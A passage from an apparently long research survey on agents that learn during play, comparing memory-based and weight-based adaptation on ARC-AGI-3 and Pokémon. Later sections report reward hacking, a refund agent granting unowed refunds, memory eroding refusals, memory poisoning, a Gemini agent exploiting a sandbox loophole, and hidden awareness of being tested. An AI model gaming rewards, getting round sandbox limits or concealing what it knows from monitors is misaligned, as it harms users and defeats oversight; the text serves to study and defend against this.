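| Reasoning effort | High only, because time was short | A different setting |
| Harness | Minimal, without tools | Coding agent with persistent memory and a supervisor |
| Score | 30.16% | 100% |

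NVIDIA warns that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution. The comparison does show that the model's weights did not limit it to 30%, at least on the public games, since the same model can play them perfectly in another harness. It is unclear how much of the result came from learning during play, because Opus 5 may have seen the public games in training.

It also doesn't show that AVO's design was responsible. VISTA and Tycho, which have quite different designs, also scored 100% with Opus 5, and Berman's run came close with a much simpler setup, so AVO's memory and supervisor can't have been necessary for a score near the top. They may have made play more efficient, since AVO used about 12% fewer actions than VISTA, but NVIDIA notes that the two systems differ in too many ways to tell.

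A coding environment alone doesn't guarantee such results. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Opus 5 at xhigh effort averaged 39.95% on the twenty held-out games with harnesses it had written and revised. These harnesses relied mainly on code written before play and called the model about 18 times per game. Tycho, which scored 100% on each of those games with the same model at the same effort, made roughly 600 calls per game. Opus 5's own harnesses probably scored lower because an agent can't learn much during a game if its harness seldom calls the model, though Tycho's builders had also used all the public games to choose their design.

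Human builders may not keep this advantage for long. In the same study, the harnesses that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6% and 97.6%.

### What counts as a fair harness

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which of these conditions a benchmark should use. ARC Prize wants to test how a general system handles a problem nobody prepared it for, just as human testers play the games without having seen them before. A harness made for the benchmark can contain a lot of human intelligence, which then looks like the model's. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early trial in which hired researchers built harnesses around three public games and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. However, neither tr87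 nor bp35 is among the three games it lists, so the example is better evidence that transfer is erratic than that it fails.

ARC Prize also gives every model the same minimal interface so that differences in scores reflect the models. But a shared interface can still favour some models. According to ARC Prize's testing notes, quoted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action under the original prompt. The harness carried each reply to the next turn, so an action-only reply left the model no notes to use later. ARC Prize changed the prompt to say explicitly that replies are carried forward, but did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000.

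OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use a model. Its models keep their private reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions that users don't encounter. OpenAI adds that it had previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause. Human testers also remember what they were thinking a move ago, which supports OpenAI's case for keeping the reasoning. But they did not have a code interpreter or a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats results with such tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

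According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, which allows retained reasoning and compaction. He acknowledges that companies will then be tested with different settings, and considers this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

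Chollet's rule is harder to apply to AVO. NVIDIA built AVO's core for another purpose, but its game interface borrows from VISTA, a harness made for these games. The rule is also about fairness, which is a separate issue from who did the learning. It excludes a harness that includes instructions to write a simulator, even if the agent discovers every rule in the simulator by playing, but allows a general-purpose model that learned the game in training.

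### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would cross several models with several harnesses on games that neither the models nor the builders have seen, and change the carried state partway through. The researchers would fix the harnesses before anyone creates the games. Each agent would play, say, the first three levels of a game, and the researchers would save its carried state. They would then start several copies of the agent at level 4, each with a different carried state:

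| Carried state at level 4 | What good play on the remaining levels would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent's own | The agent can play the game, for whatever reason |
| None | The model can do without the earlier experience |
| Another model's, from the same game | The lessons are in the text or programs, and other models can use them |
| The agent's own, from a different game | General advice or a familiar format is enough |

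Write $Y(m,h,z)$ for the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on the remaining levels, given carried state $z$. The value of what the agent learned in the first three levels is then

$$Y(m,h,z_{\text{own}}) - Y(m,h,z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the state before play. Replacing $z_0$ with the state from a different game gives the value of what it learned about this game in particular. If the gap is large for one model and small for another in the same harness, the second model may have failed to learn or may not have needed to. Its score without the carried state would tell us which.

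ARC-AGI-3 suits this design because its games are deterministic, so the researchers can replay the recorded moves to bring every copy to the same position. They can exchange notes, logs and programs between models, but not a company's hidden reasoning state, which only that company's models can read. They can remove that state by starting a new conversation. They would need about ten runs of each combination to reduce the margin due to chance from 11 points to about 3.5.

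*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* ran parts of this experiment by exchanging harnesses between models. Harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve the scores of two weaker models, Terra and Luna. Scores with harnesses built by Claude Sonnet stayed near zero, even when Sol was playing. In these tests, doing well took both a strong player and a good harness. The paper did not test Sol with harnesses built by Terra or Luna.

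Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. If Flash scores much lower without the manuals, GPT-5.6 did most of the learning, and Flash's score shows that one model can write down what it learned for another to use.

The public games are now too easy for the full experiment. In the latest results from Lehmann and colleagues, every combination of model and design averages at least 98.68% on them, so the combinations now differ only in cost and the number of actions they use. Which design helps depends on the model. The GPT-6.2 models use fewer actions when they keep an executable game model, while the Claude models, which don't build one unprompted, benefit from automatic repair. Cost is now much less of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Sol completed the public set perfectly for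 about $31, less than four months after Opus 5 did so for $2,986.

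## What changing the weights adds

GPT-6.2 Sol completed the public ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights fixed. Some researchers have tried training an agent's weights on its experience, either in addition to storing that experience outside the weights or instead of doing so.

If an agent discovers that pale blue cells are ice, it can write this down and include the note in the input to the next model call. To put the same lesson into the weights, someone has to collect examples of better and worse moves near ice and run a training step that makes the better moves more probable. After that, the input doesn't need to mention ice. A common method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA typically matches full training while updating less than 1% of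 the parameters.

| | Carried state | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A note can change the very next move | A lesson takes effect after a training update |
| Data needed | One surprising event can be enough | Usually many examples, or repeated use of a few |
| Capacity | The context window limits what the model reads at once, though files can hold far more | Lessons take no space in the input, but new ones can interfere with old ones |
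| Permanence | Lasts until the agent deletes it, rewrites it or stops reading it | Affects every later call until further training overwrites it |
| Reversibility | Anyone can delete one line | Restoring an old copy undoes everything since, and removing one lesson is hard |
| Cost | The agent pays to read the text each time | Most of the cost comes at training, which requires access to the weights |

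Training a network on a new task can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a problem now usually called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces it back to 1989, when researchers demonstrated the effect. Written memory can lose information too. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of loss in one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to learn three unrelated tasks in turn: using tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. A method that rewrites the prompt improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all the gain when it moved on to biology. A training method that uses the model's previous version as a teacher finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

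The order reversed when the researchers taught the model facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. Both methods made the model less accurate on facts that had not changed, but training reduced accuracy more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 with training and from 0.32 to 0.26 with the rewritten prompt.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

If a model can already act on good information, an agent may only need to supply it. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* with 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a Python library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting database queries. Tasks in the same setting came one after another, so what the agent learned on one could help with the next. The score for each task came from attempts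 the agent made before learning from that task.

The model was Qwen3.5-9B. In one condition, it read records of its earlier successful attempts, with no summaries or playbook. Other conditions combined reading these records with training, or used training alone. One training method, GRPO, is reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. The other, SDPO, shows the model a successful attempt or the feedback, then trains it to give similar answers without seeing either.

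| Training | No earlier attempts in the input | Earlier successes in the input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| SDPO | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Reading old attempts added 20.6 percentage points to the score, and training with GRPO added 8.2. When the model could already read old attempts, GRPO added only 2.2 points, which could be chance. GRPO helped more reliably when the input also included failed attempts, adding 6.3 points and raising the score in all 20 comparisons.

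If anything, these conditions favoured training. The agent made 16 attempts at each task from a fresh start, which gave GRPO many attempts to compare, whereas an agent halfway through a Pokémon cave gets only one. The memory also benefited, since it could store any successful attempt among the 16.

Evidence from games points the same way but is harder to interpret. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate text adventures with new objects, recipes and rules. An agent that kept its whole history in the input completed 47.7% of the main quest stages on average, compared with 19.3% for an agent that trained on its experience during play. But the first agent used GPT-5 and the second used the much smaller Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

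The better agent was also expensive, using about 51,600 tokens per step in five of the games while the others used 2,500 to 3,400. If each step adds $c$ tokens and the model rereads everything at every step, then $n$ steps require it to read

$$c(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, so a game twice as long costs about four times as much to read. A searchable log avoids most of this. Another approach, in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), turns recent history into questions and answers every so often and trains a small set of weights on them, so that the text can leave the input. Less frequent updates save training but leave a longer input in the meantime.

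### The case for training

A note can give an agent knowledge of what to do, but not the skill to do it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that trains a model while people use it, and tested it on a task where this difference matters. The defending model had to follow several complex rules while an attacking model tried, over several messages, to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before any learning, the attacks cut the defender's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

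The service stores each conversation and its score in a buffer, and a second graphics card trains an adapter in the background on random samples from that buffer. The service then loads the new adapter directly into the running model. GRPO wouldn't work here because each conversation happens only once, so there is nothing to compare it with. The service instead uses each conversation for several updates. With one of the training methods, results improved as the service kept conversations for more updates, up to 25. They became unstable at 50, by which point the old conversations came from a model that behaved quite differently from the current one.

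Fallah and colleagues divided 100 scenarios into five groups and trained Qwen3-8B on one group after another:

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting, in points | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

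PPO and REINFORCE++ are forms of reinforcement learning. SDPO tripled the final score of the agent that read earlier examples, which ended up slightly below the model that had learned nothing. But in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, SDPO did worse than no training.

The two results probably differ because the tasks do. An agent repairing a library mostly needs facts, such as where a function is, and an old attempt contains them, whereas a model under pressure to break a rule already has the rule in its context. However, Fallah and colleagues didn't test a written defence strategy, and a stronger model might benefit more from one than an 8-billion-parameter model does from examples.

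Training can also restore a habit that memory weakens. On the database tasks, agents that read old attempts increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents trained with GRPO tested their queries again, and in the other settings still avoided looking up things they already knew. Nobody tried the simpler remedy of adding "test the query first" to the instructions.

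Training also works well when agents can practice at length against opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes agents that learned a card game by self-play. The champion won 92.2% of its games against two open language models and 89.3% against a player that moved at random, so the language models did no better than the random player. These results don't show how well a frontier model with good notes would play.

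Memory that an agent keeps rewriting can also get worse, as in context collapse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that ended up worse at the same problems its lessons came from. This is at least as much a reason to keep the original records as to train the model.

### Training in a game that never restarts

Reinforcement learning on Pokémon predates most of the agents in this field. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that reached Cerulean City, past the first gym, and found that the results were vulnerable to the design of the reward. In the last part of their Continual Harness study, Karten and colleagues instead train an open model, Google's Gemma 4, while the refiner keeps editing its harness.

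Gemma first trained on records of Gemini 3.1 Pro playing, then had a round of reinforcement learning on saved situations. Neither step produced meaningful progress in the game. After that, the training loop repeated four steps:

1. Gemma plays Pokémon Red for 256 steps, with the refiner active.
2. A reward model, here Gemini 3 Flash, scores each step in the light of the steps around it.
3. Where the scores are low, Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as a teacher and supplies better responses to the same situations.
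4. Gemma trains on the corrected record, and the next 256 steps begin from the point where the last ones ended.

The score is a weighted sum,

$$R = 0.4\,P + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,Q + 0.1\,F,$$

where $P$ is progress, $A$ is whether the action was correct, $Q$ is the quality of the reasoning and $F$ is whether the reply had the right format.

The third step corrects a weakness of learning from a good player's games, which contain only the situations that a good player gets into. If Gemma walks into a corner that Gemini would never have entered, a correction made there shows how to get out, which the recorded games don't.

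Karten and colleagues plot five runs, some from the start of the game and some from later points, such as just after the rival battle in Cerulean City. All five reached new milestones, mostly in bursts. Rewards rose and fell throughout, and the largest advances followed several consecutive rounds with rewards near or above 0.40. Rewards dropped whenever the researchers resumed training from a saved checkpoint, and took two or three rounds to recover.

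This result is promising but weaker than the rising graph suggests. The five runs are the ones that advanced, so they don't show how often the method fails. The milestone count also can't fall, because every round starts from the saved game. An agent that wanders for long enough may reach the next milestone by luck. An untrained Gemma made no progress, but it could barely produce a valid command. A better control would be Gemma after its initial training, with the refiner on and its weights fixed, playing for the same number of steps.

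Some of the credit for the learning also belongs to the teacher. Karten and colleagues write that the open models they tried, which had up to 31 billion parameters, were not capable enough to teach themselves. The student's size is uncertain because the appendix gives it as 31 billion parameters in one place and 26 billion in another.

The researchers also didn't compare their loop with one that resets the game, which they list as an open question. Resets would give the model more variety, since 256 steps of practice in one cave may be nearly identical. They didn't train for long enough to see where progress levels off.

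### Training a model to write memories

Training can also improve the update rule $U$ and leave the player alone. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained one language model, MemoPilot, to write memories for another model whose weights stay fixed. After game $t$, the writer $G$ reads the record of the game, $e_t$, and its previous memory, and produces a new one:

$$m_t = G(e_t, m_{t-1}).$$

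Each memory has three tiers. The first is an analysis of the last game. The second is a list of beliefs about the opponent, each with its evidence and a status of "hypothesis", "verified" or "confirmed". The third, a short set of instructions, is the only part the player sees. Between games, the writer proposes an explanation of the opponent's behaviour, checks it against the next game, then promotes or revises it.

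The games were six-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and hands of a two-player form of poker. In poker, the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards, which removes much of the luck. The opponents were language models with fixed strategies, such as playing passively and then raising hard late in the hand. The tests used 41 strategies that did not appear in the writer's training.

To train the writer, Cai and colleagues ran 16 copies of each series of games in parallel. They credited each memory with the result of the next game, minus the average result across the copies:

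$$A_{i,t} = r_{i,t+1} - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_{j,t+1}.$$

Crediting a memory with all later games worked much worse, with a poker score of 0.61 instead of 2.03. Later results depend on later cards, which have nothing to do with the memory.

These are the average scores over five games, with Qwen2.5-14B as the player. The first column counts rounds won minus rounds lost, and the second counts chips:

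| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy by experienced players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Memory from the same writer, untrained | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Memory from DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| Memory from the trained writer | 3.28 | 2.03 |

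The player did poorly even when it knew exactly what its opponent would do. The same player could do far better with more usable instructions (bottom row), so its poor results don't show that it needed training. The trained writer also helped a player it had never worked with, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 3.27 and 1.31. But in poker, memories from an untrained Gemini 3.0 Flash helped that larger player almost as much, with a score of 1.16.

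These gains come from adaptation between runs, and they depend on the opponent staying roughly the same. When the opponent changed every two games, the poker score fell from 2.03 to 1.21. The writer gathers evidence before revising its conclusions, so one unlucky hand is less likely to mislead it, but it is slow to detect that an opponent has reversed its strategy.

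## When adaptation changes behaviour in unwanted ways

An agent can learn accurately from its experience and still behave in a way nobody wanted. Suppose a customer-service agent notices that people who get refunds leave high ratings. It starts granting refunds that the company doesn't owe, and its ratings rise. The Pokémon agent that tried to fly to the Power Plant held a false belief, which better learning could have corrected. The refund agent's belief is true, so better learning would only make it give money away faster.

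An agent can come to learn the wrong thing in at least three ways:

- It pursues the feedback signal at the expense of the intended goal, as the refund agent does.
- It gradually loses caution as its memory fills with examples of getting things done.
- An outsider plants a lesson in something the agent reads.

Nearly all the measurements come from office, web and coding tasks, so nobody knows how often any of this happens in a long game.

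### Chasing the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers first studied it mainly in training, where rewards change the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that it can also arise when a system picks the best-scoring of several outputs or keeps revising a prompt. In 2024, several groups, including Pan and colleagues, described in-context reward hacking, which happens while a model works, without any change to its weights.

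Unwanted changes in behaviour depend on a feedback loop in which the agent acts, the result goes into its next input, and it adjusts its next action to get a better result. Suppose an agent writes social-media posts and sees that an angry one got 400 replies and a calm one got 30. It makes the next post a little angrier, and the one after that angrier still. The posts can become abusive without the agent deciding to be abusive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses rising toxicity in pursuit of engagement as an example of this loop.

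*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, GPT-4o and two smaller models in almost the same reflection loop that Shinn and colleagues used. The models learned to game the tasks, although earlier researchers had predicted that this would take deliberate training.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave newer models wrong feedback. They swapped the expected outputs of two test cases in each of 184 programming problems, so that only an incorrect program could pass those tests. The model wrote a program, saw one test that it failed, and revised the program over up to eight turns. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised some correct programs into incorrect ones. Claude got steadily worse over the turns, although it steadily improved when the tests were correct.

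Only some of this is hacking. A model that adds a line to return the demanded answer for one input is gaming the test, but most of the models rarely did so. More often, the model concluded that it had misread the problem and rewrote its program to solve a different one. That is closer to an honest mistake, since a programmer who trusted the tests might do the same. Training on examples with wrong feedback cut cases in one small model from 855 to 85. The model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become less likely to accept feedback in general.

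The closest evidence from games is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), where models played small grid puzzles in which the visible reward differs from the designer's hidden goal. In Boat Race, the goal is to complete laps, but the reward comes from stepping onto arrow tiles. In one game, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile, and continued even after its reasoning mentioned that it had been going back and forth.

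This behaviour was also a poor way to collect the visible reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points, while a Qwen model that ran proper laps averaged 24.1. GPT-5-mini had therefore learned the wrong behaviour and also failed to find one that earned more reward. When the researchers told a different Qwen model to complete laps, its score on the hidden goal rose from −9.1 to 22.0, though the lap-running model scored 48.4 without being told. The models saw only the last four steps, so these results are weak evidence about lessons that build up over a long game.

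#### The refund agent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call an agent's changes to itself "misevolution" when they lead to harmful results. The refund agent is one of their examples. They simulated 100 rounds with customers and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from this it inferred the rule that refunds bring good ratings.

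In a larger test of 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, the researchers wrote the agents' past experiences to encourage a bad shortcut. In one case, a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. The seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. This figure measures how readily a model follows a bad precedent, not how often an agent would create one by itself.

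If the unwanted behaviour an agent learns is written down as instructions, someone can delete them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one model improve another's instructions using a faulty reward. One such reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user trusted AI. Another model then removed the instructions that described how to exploit the reward, which made the unwanted behaviour less common and improved performance on the real goal. The conditions were favourable because this model knew which exploit to look for.

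### Losing caution

An agent can also become less careful without any reward for carelessness. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work, then asked it to write harmful code. In a separate test, they had a program search for a better workflow, meaning the way several model calls divide up a task and combine their answers. The weights stayed fixed in both tests:

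| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful code before | Harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The workflow that the search selected looked harmless. It produced three answers independently and then combined them, favouring detailed answers. That preference is useful for ordinary code, but when the request was harmful, the most detailed answer could also be the most dangerous.

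Their test of tools is harder to interpret. Eight models each created a tool for one task and were then given a similar task in which security mattered. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The test didn't include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it doesn't show that saving tools made agents less safe. In one example, though, reuse was clearly the problem. An agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

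Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that memory had a similar effect on seven models, though it held only experience from harmless tasks. On a set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o complied 37% of the time without experience and 51% with it. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, it complied 38% of the time, so the longer prompt was not the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 17% of the time without experience, 22% with it and 17% with the extra instructions.

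The researchers attribute the change mainly to what the agent stores. Its memories describe how to complete tasks, such as opening a cupboard and putting something inside, and contain nothing about when to refuse. But part of the increase comes from greater competence. The researchers examined cases in which experience had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the cases in simulated households, depending on the model, experience mainly corrected the format of the agent's replies, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed.

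Storing examples of refusals limited the damage, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

An agent may also lose a rule that made it careful. *HarnessSafe* (2026) cites work in which safety constraints disappeared when a harness compacted or dropped older context. In a long game, a summary could omit an instruction given on move 30 just as easily as the discovery about the green square.

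### Lessons planted by someone else

Memory poisoning exploits an agent's ordinary note-taking. The agent reads something written by an outsider, such as a message or a web page, and saves a harmful or false lesson from it. Later it retrieves the lesson and treats it as established knowledge. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such memories as "silently authoritative". The agent might have doubted a stranger's message on first reading, but the saved note may not include its source.

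Such a lesson comes from someone else's experience, so it isn't itself online adaptation, but the agent may later combine it with its own lessons. In a single-player Pokémon game, there are few ways for such a lesson to reach the agent unless it can search the web or inherits notes from a stranger. In a game with other players, any message could be an attempt to introduce one.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that memory poisoning remained effective across a range of open and commercial models and several kinds of memory system. Defences that screen a memory when the agent saves it worked much less well against attacks subtler than a directly corrupted entry. Some entries are harmful only in combination with others or in a particular later situation, so inspecting each one by itself can miss them.

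*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. However, some published attack success rates probably overstate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier study, which reported planting its entries in memory more than 95% of the time, largely used idealised conditions.

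#### Tests of defences

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, compared two defences on requests for advice about subjects such as health and money. The agent's memory contained both correct and misleading entries. After each round, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, and the agent's reply went into its memory. These are GPT-5's rates of unsafe answers:

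| Defence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Safety instructions | 29% | 60% | 65% |
| Safety instructions and a tool for correcting memories | 16% | 44% | 46% |

The correction tool came with web search, so some of its benefit may come from looking up facts. On office tasks, where the agent had the correction tool but no search, GPT-5's unsafe rate in the third round was 74%, compared with 77% with safety instructions alone and 87% with no defence. In both kinds of task, the agent was less safe in the third round than in the first, whatever the defence.

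### The sandbox loophole

One case from Gemini Plays Pokémon is harder to judge. The model could write its own tools, which ran in a sandbox meant to limit what code can do. The `autopress_buttons` setting let a tool's output press buttons automatically. According to Karten and colleagues, the model turned a loophole in this arrangement into a general routine called `press_sequence` without being prompted. They mention this in a single clause and don't explain what the loophole allowed, but the routine's name suggests that it sent a series of button presses.

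Karten and colleagues evidently regard the routine as ingenious, since they list it alongside the truth table for the switch puzzle as an example of the model building its own harness. There is a good case for that view, because the developers gave the model general tools so that it could find better ways to play, and pressing several buttons in a row breaks no rule of Pokémon.

Whether the workaround was a breach depends on why the limit existed. If the limit was an accident of the software, working around it did no harm. But the developers may have wanted the model to look at the screen between presses, in which case the routine removed a safeguard. The word "loophole" suggests that they hadn't intended the behaviour, but doesn't show that they had forbidden it.

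A clear instruction would have settled whether the routine was allowed. "Code in the sandbox may calculate and return text, but must not press buttons" would have forbidden it, while "you may automate button presses in any way that works" would have permitted it. Developers can't anticipate every loophole, so a more general instruction would be more useful: "If a tool can do something its description doesn't mention, report it before you save it as a routine." Such reporting would have taken little extra effort in this project, since the developers were already watching the livestream.

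Saving the loophole matters more than using it once, because each later call to `press_sequence` looks like ordinary use of a skill. An agent that inherited the harness would have no reason to suspect that the routine began as a workaround. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that an update's success is evidence that the update is useful, but doesn't give the agent permission to use it more widely.

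### Testing an agent that keeps changing

A safety test of a fresh agent measures how it acts with its starting state, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, z_0)$. Weeks later, the weights $\theta$ are the same but the state has changed, so the agent acts from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, z_t)$. The test result is still correct for $z_0$, but it may no longer describe the agent people are using.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with fairly recent models in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They gave assistants for software developers 20 tasks. For each task, the assistant's memory held a different workflow note that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded the note with between zero and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated history. More history led to more exposures in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the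 smallest increase. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two of the 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six tasks) on the other. None of the agents flagged the problem.

The natural reply is to repeat the test on the adapted agent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues do this for office assistants in four steps:

1. They build up the agent's memory from its first $\ell$ interactions.
2. They run a fixed set of test requests against a read-only copy of that memory, so that the tests leave no trace in it.
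3. They run the same requests without any memory.
4. They repeat the procedure for larger values of $\ell$.

Let $T$ be the set of test requests. Let $U(x,\ell)$ be 1 if the agent answers request $x$ unsafely with the memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory. Otherwise it is 0. The rate of violations that the memory caused is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U(x,\ell).$$

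The requests have to stay the same because an agent's work can change over time. When the researchers ran an assistant on real emails from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse, violations accumulated even without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive. If the researchers had only counted violations over time, they would have wrongly attributed all of them to memory.

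In two simulated offices, $q$ rose to 30–50% for memory systems that searched far back, and often stayed at 10–20% for one that kept only recent interactions. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. On randomly chosen requests, $q$ also trended upward but was lower.

Saved games would make this kind of testing easy, because researchers could start a copy of the agent near a known loophole and discard the copy afterwards. Nobody appears to have done this with a long-running Pokémon agent.

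Repeated tests can still miss a sudden change. The refund agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60, and the harm in between would have gone unnoticed. Testing after every significant edit to the carried state would catch such changes sooner but require more testing. Each copy of an agent also has its own history, so a pass for one copy doesn't apply to another that has spent the same weeks with different users.

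A repaired agent needs further tests because it may relearn the unwanted lesson or still hold other notes derived from it. Chen and colleagues surveyed the field and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes adapting.

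## Whether the adaptation can be audited

To repair an agent that has picked up an unwanted lesson, someone first has to find the lesson. An audit is a check, by someone other than the agent, of how the agent has changed itself. For each change, it should answer four questions:

- What changed? The auditor needs the difference between $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, such as a new line in the notes.
- What evidence led to the change? The auditor needs the relevant part of the trajectory, and has to judge whether it supports the lesson.
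- What effect did the change have? This takes a comparison of how the agent acts with the change and without it.
- Can someone undo it?

An agent that adapts through notes and programs leaves text, whereas training alters millions of numbers, and an auditor can't point to the ones that hold a lesson about ice. Checking what an agent has taught itself would be about as hard as reviewing edits to a shared document if four conditions fully held, but each holds only partly: people can read the text, the harness can save every version of it, the text determines how the agent plays, and a reviewer has time to keep up with the edits.

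### Reading what the agent carries

Retained reasoning is the main part of the adaptation that an auditor can't read. Even ARC Prize can't read the state that its Provider Adapter preserves. An auditor could insist on the Standard harness, where everything the model carries forward is visible, but GPT-6 Astra played far worse there, so the strongest version of the agent is also the hardest for an outsider to read.

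Visible notes can be hard to understand too. A reviewer can work out Astra's shorthand by replaying the recorded moves and looking at the board, because the symbols mostly refer to things on the screen. Shorthand for a strategy or a reason would be harder to decode, since there would be nothing on the screen to compare it with.

Even reasoning in plain English may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

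One response is to read the model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model to do this. The first receives a list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one point and describes it in words. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out too much earns a lower reward. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal state reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

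The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Each description covers the model's state at one moment, so it doesn't list what the model has learned over a thousand moves.

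### Linking each edit to its evidence

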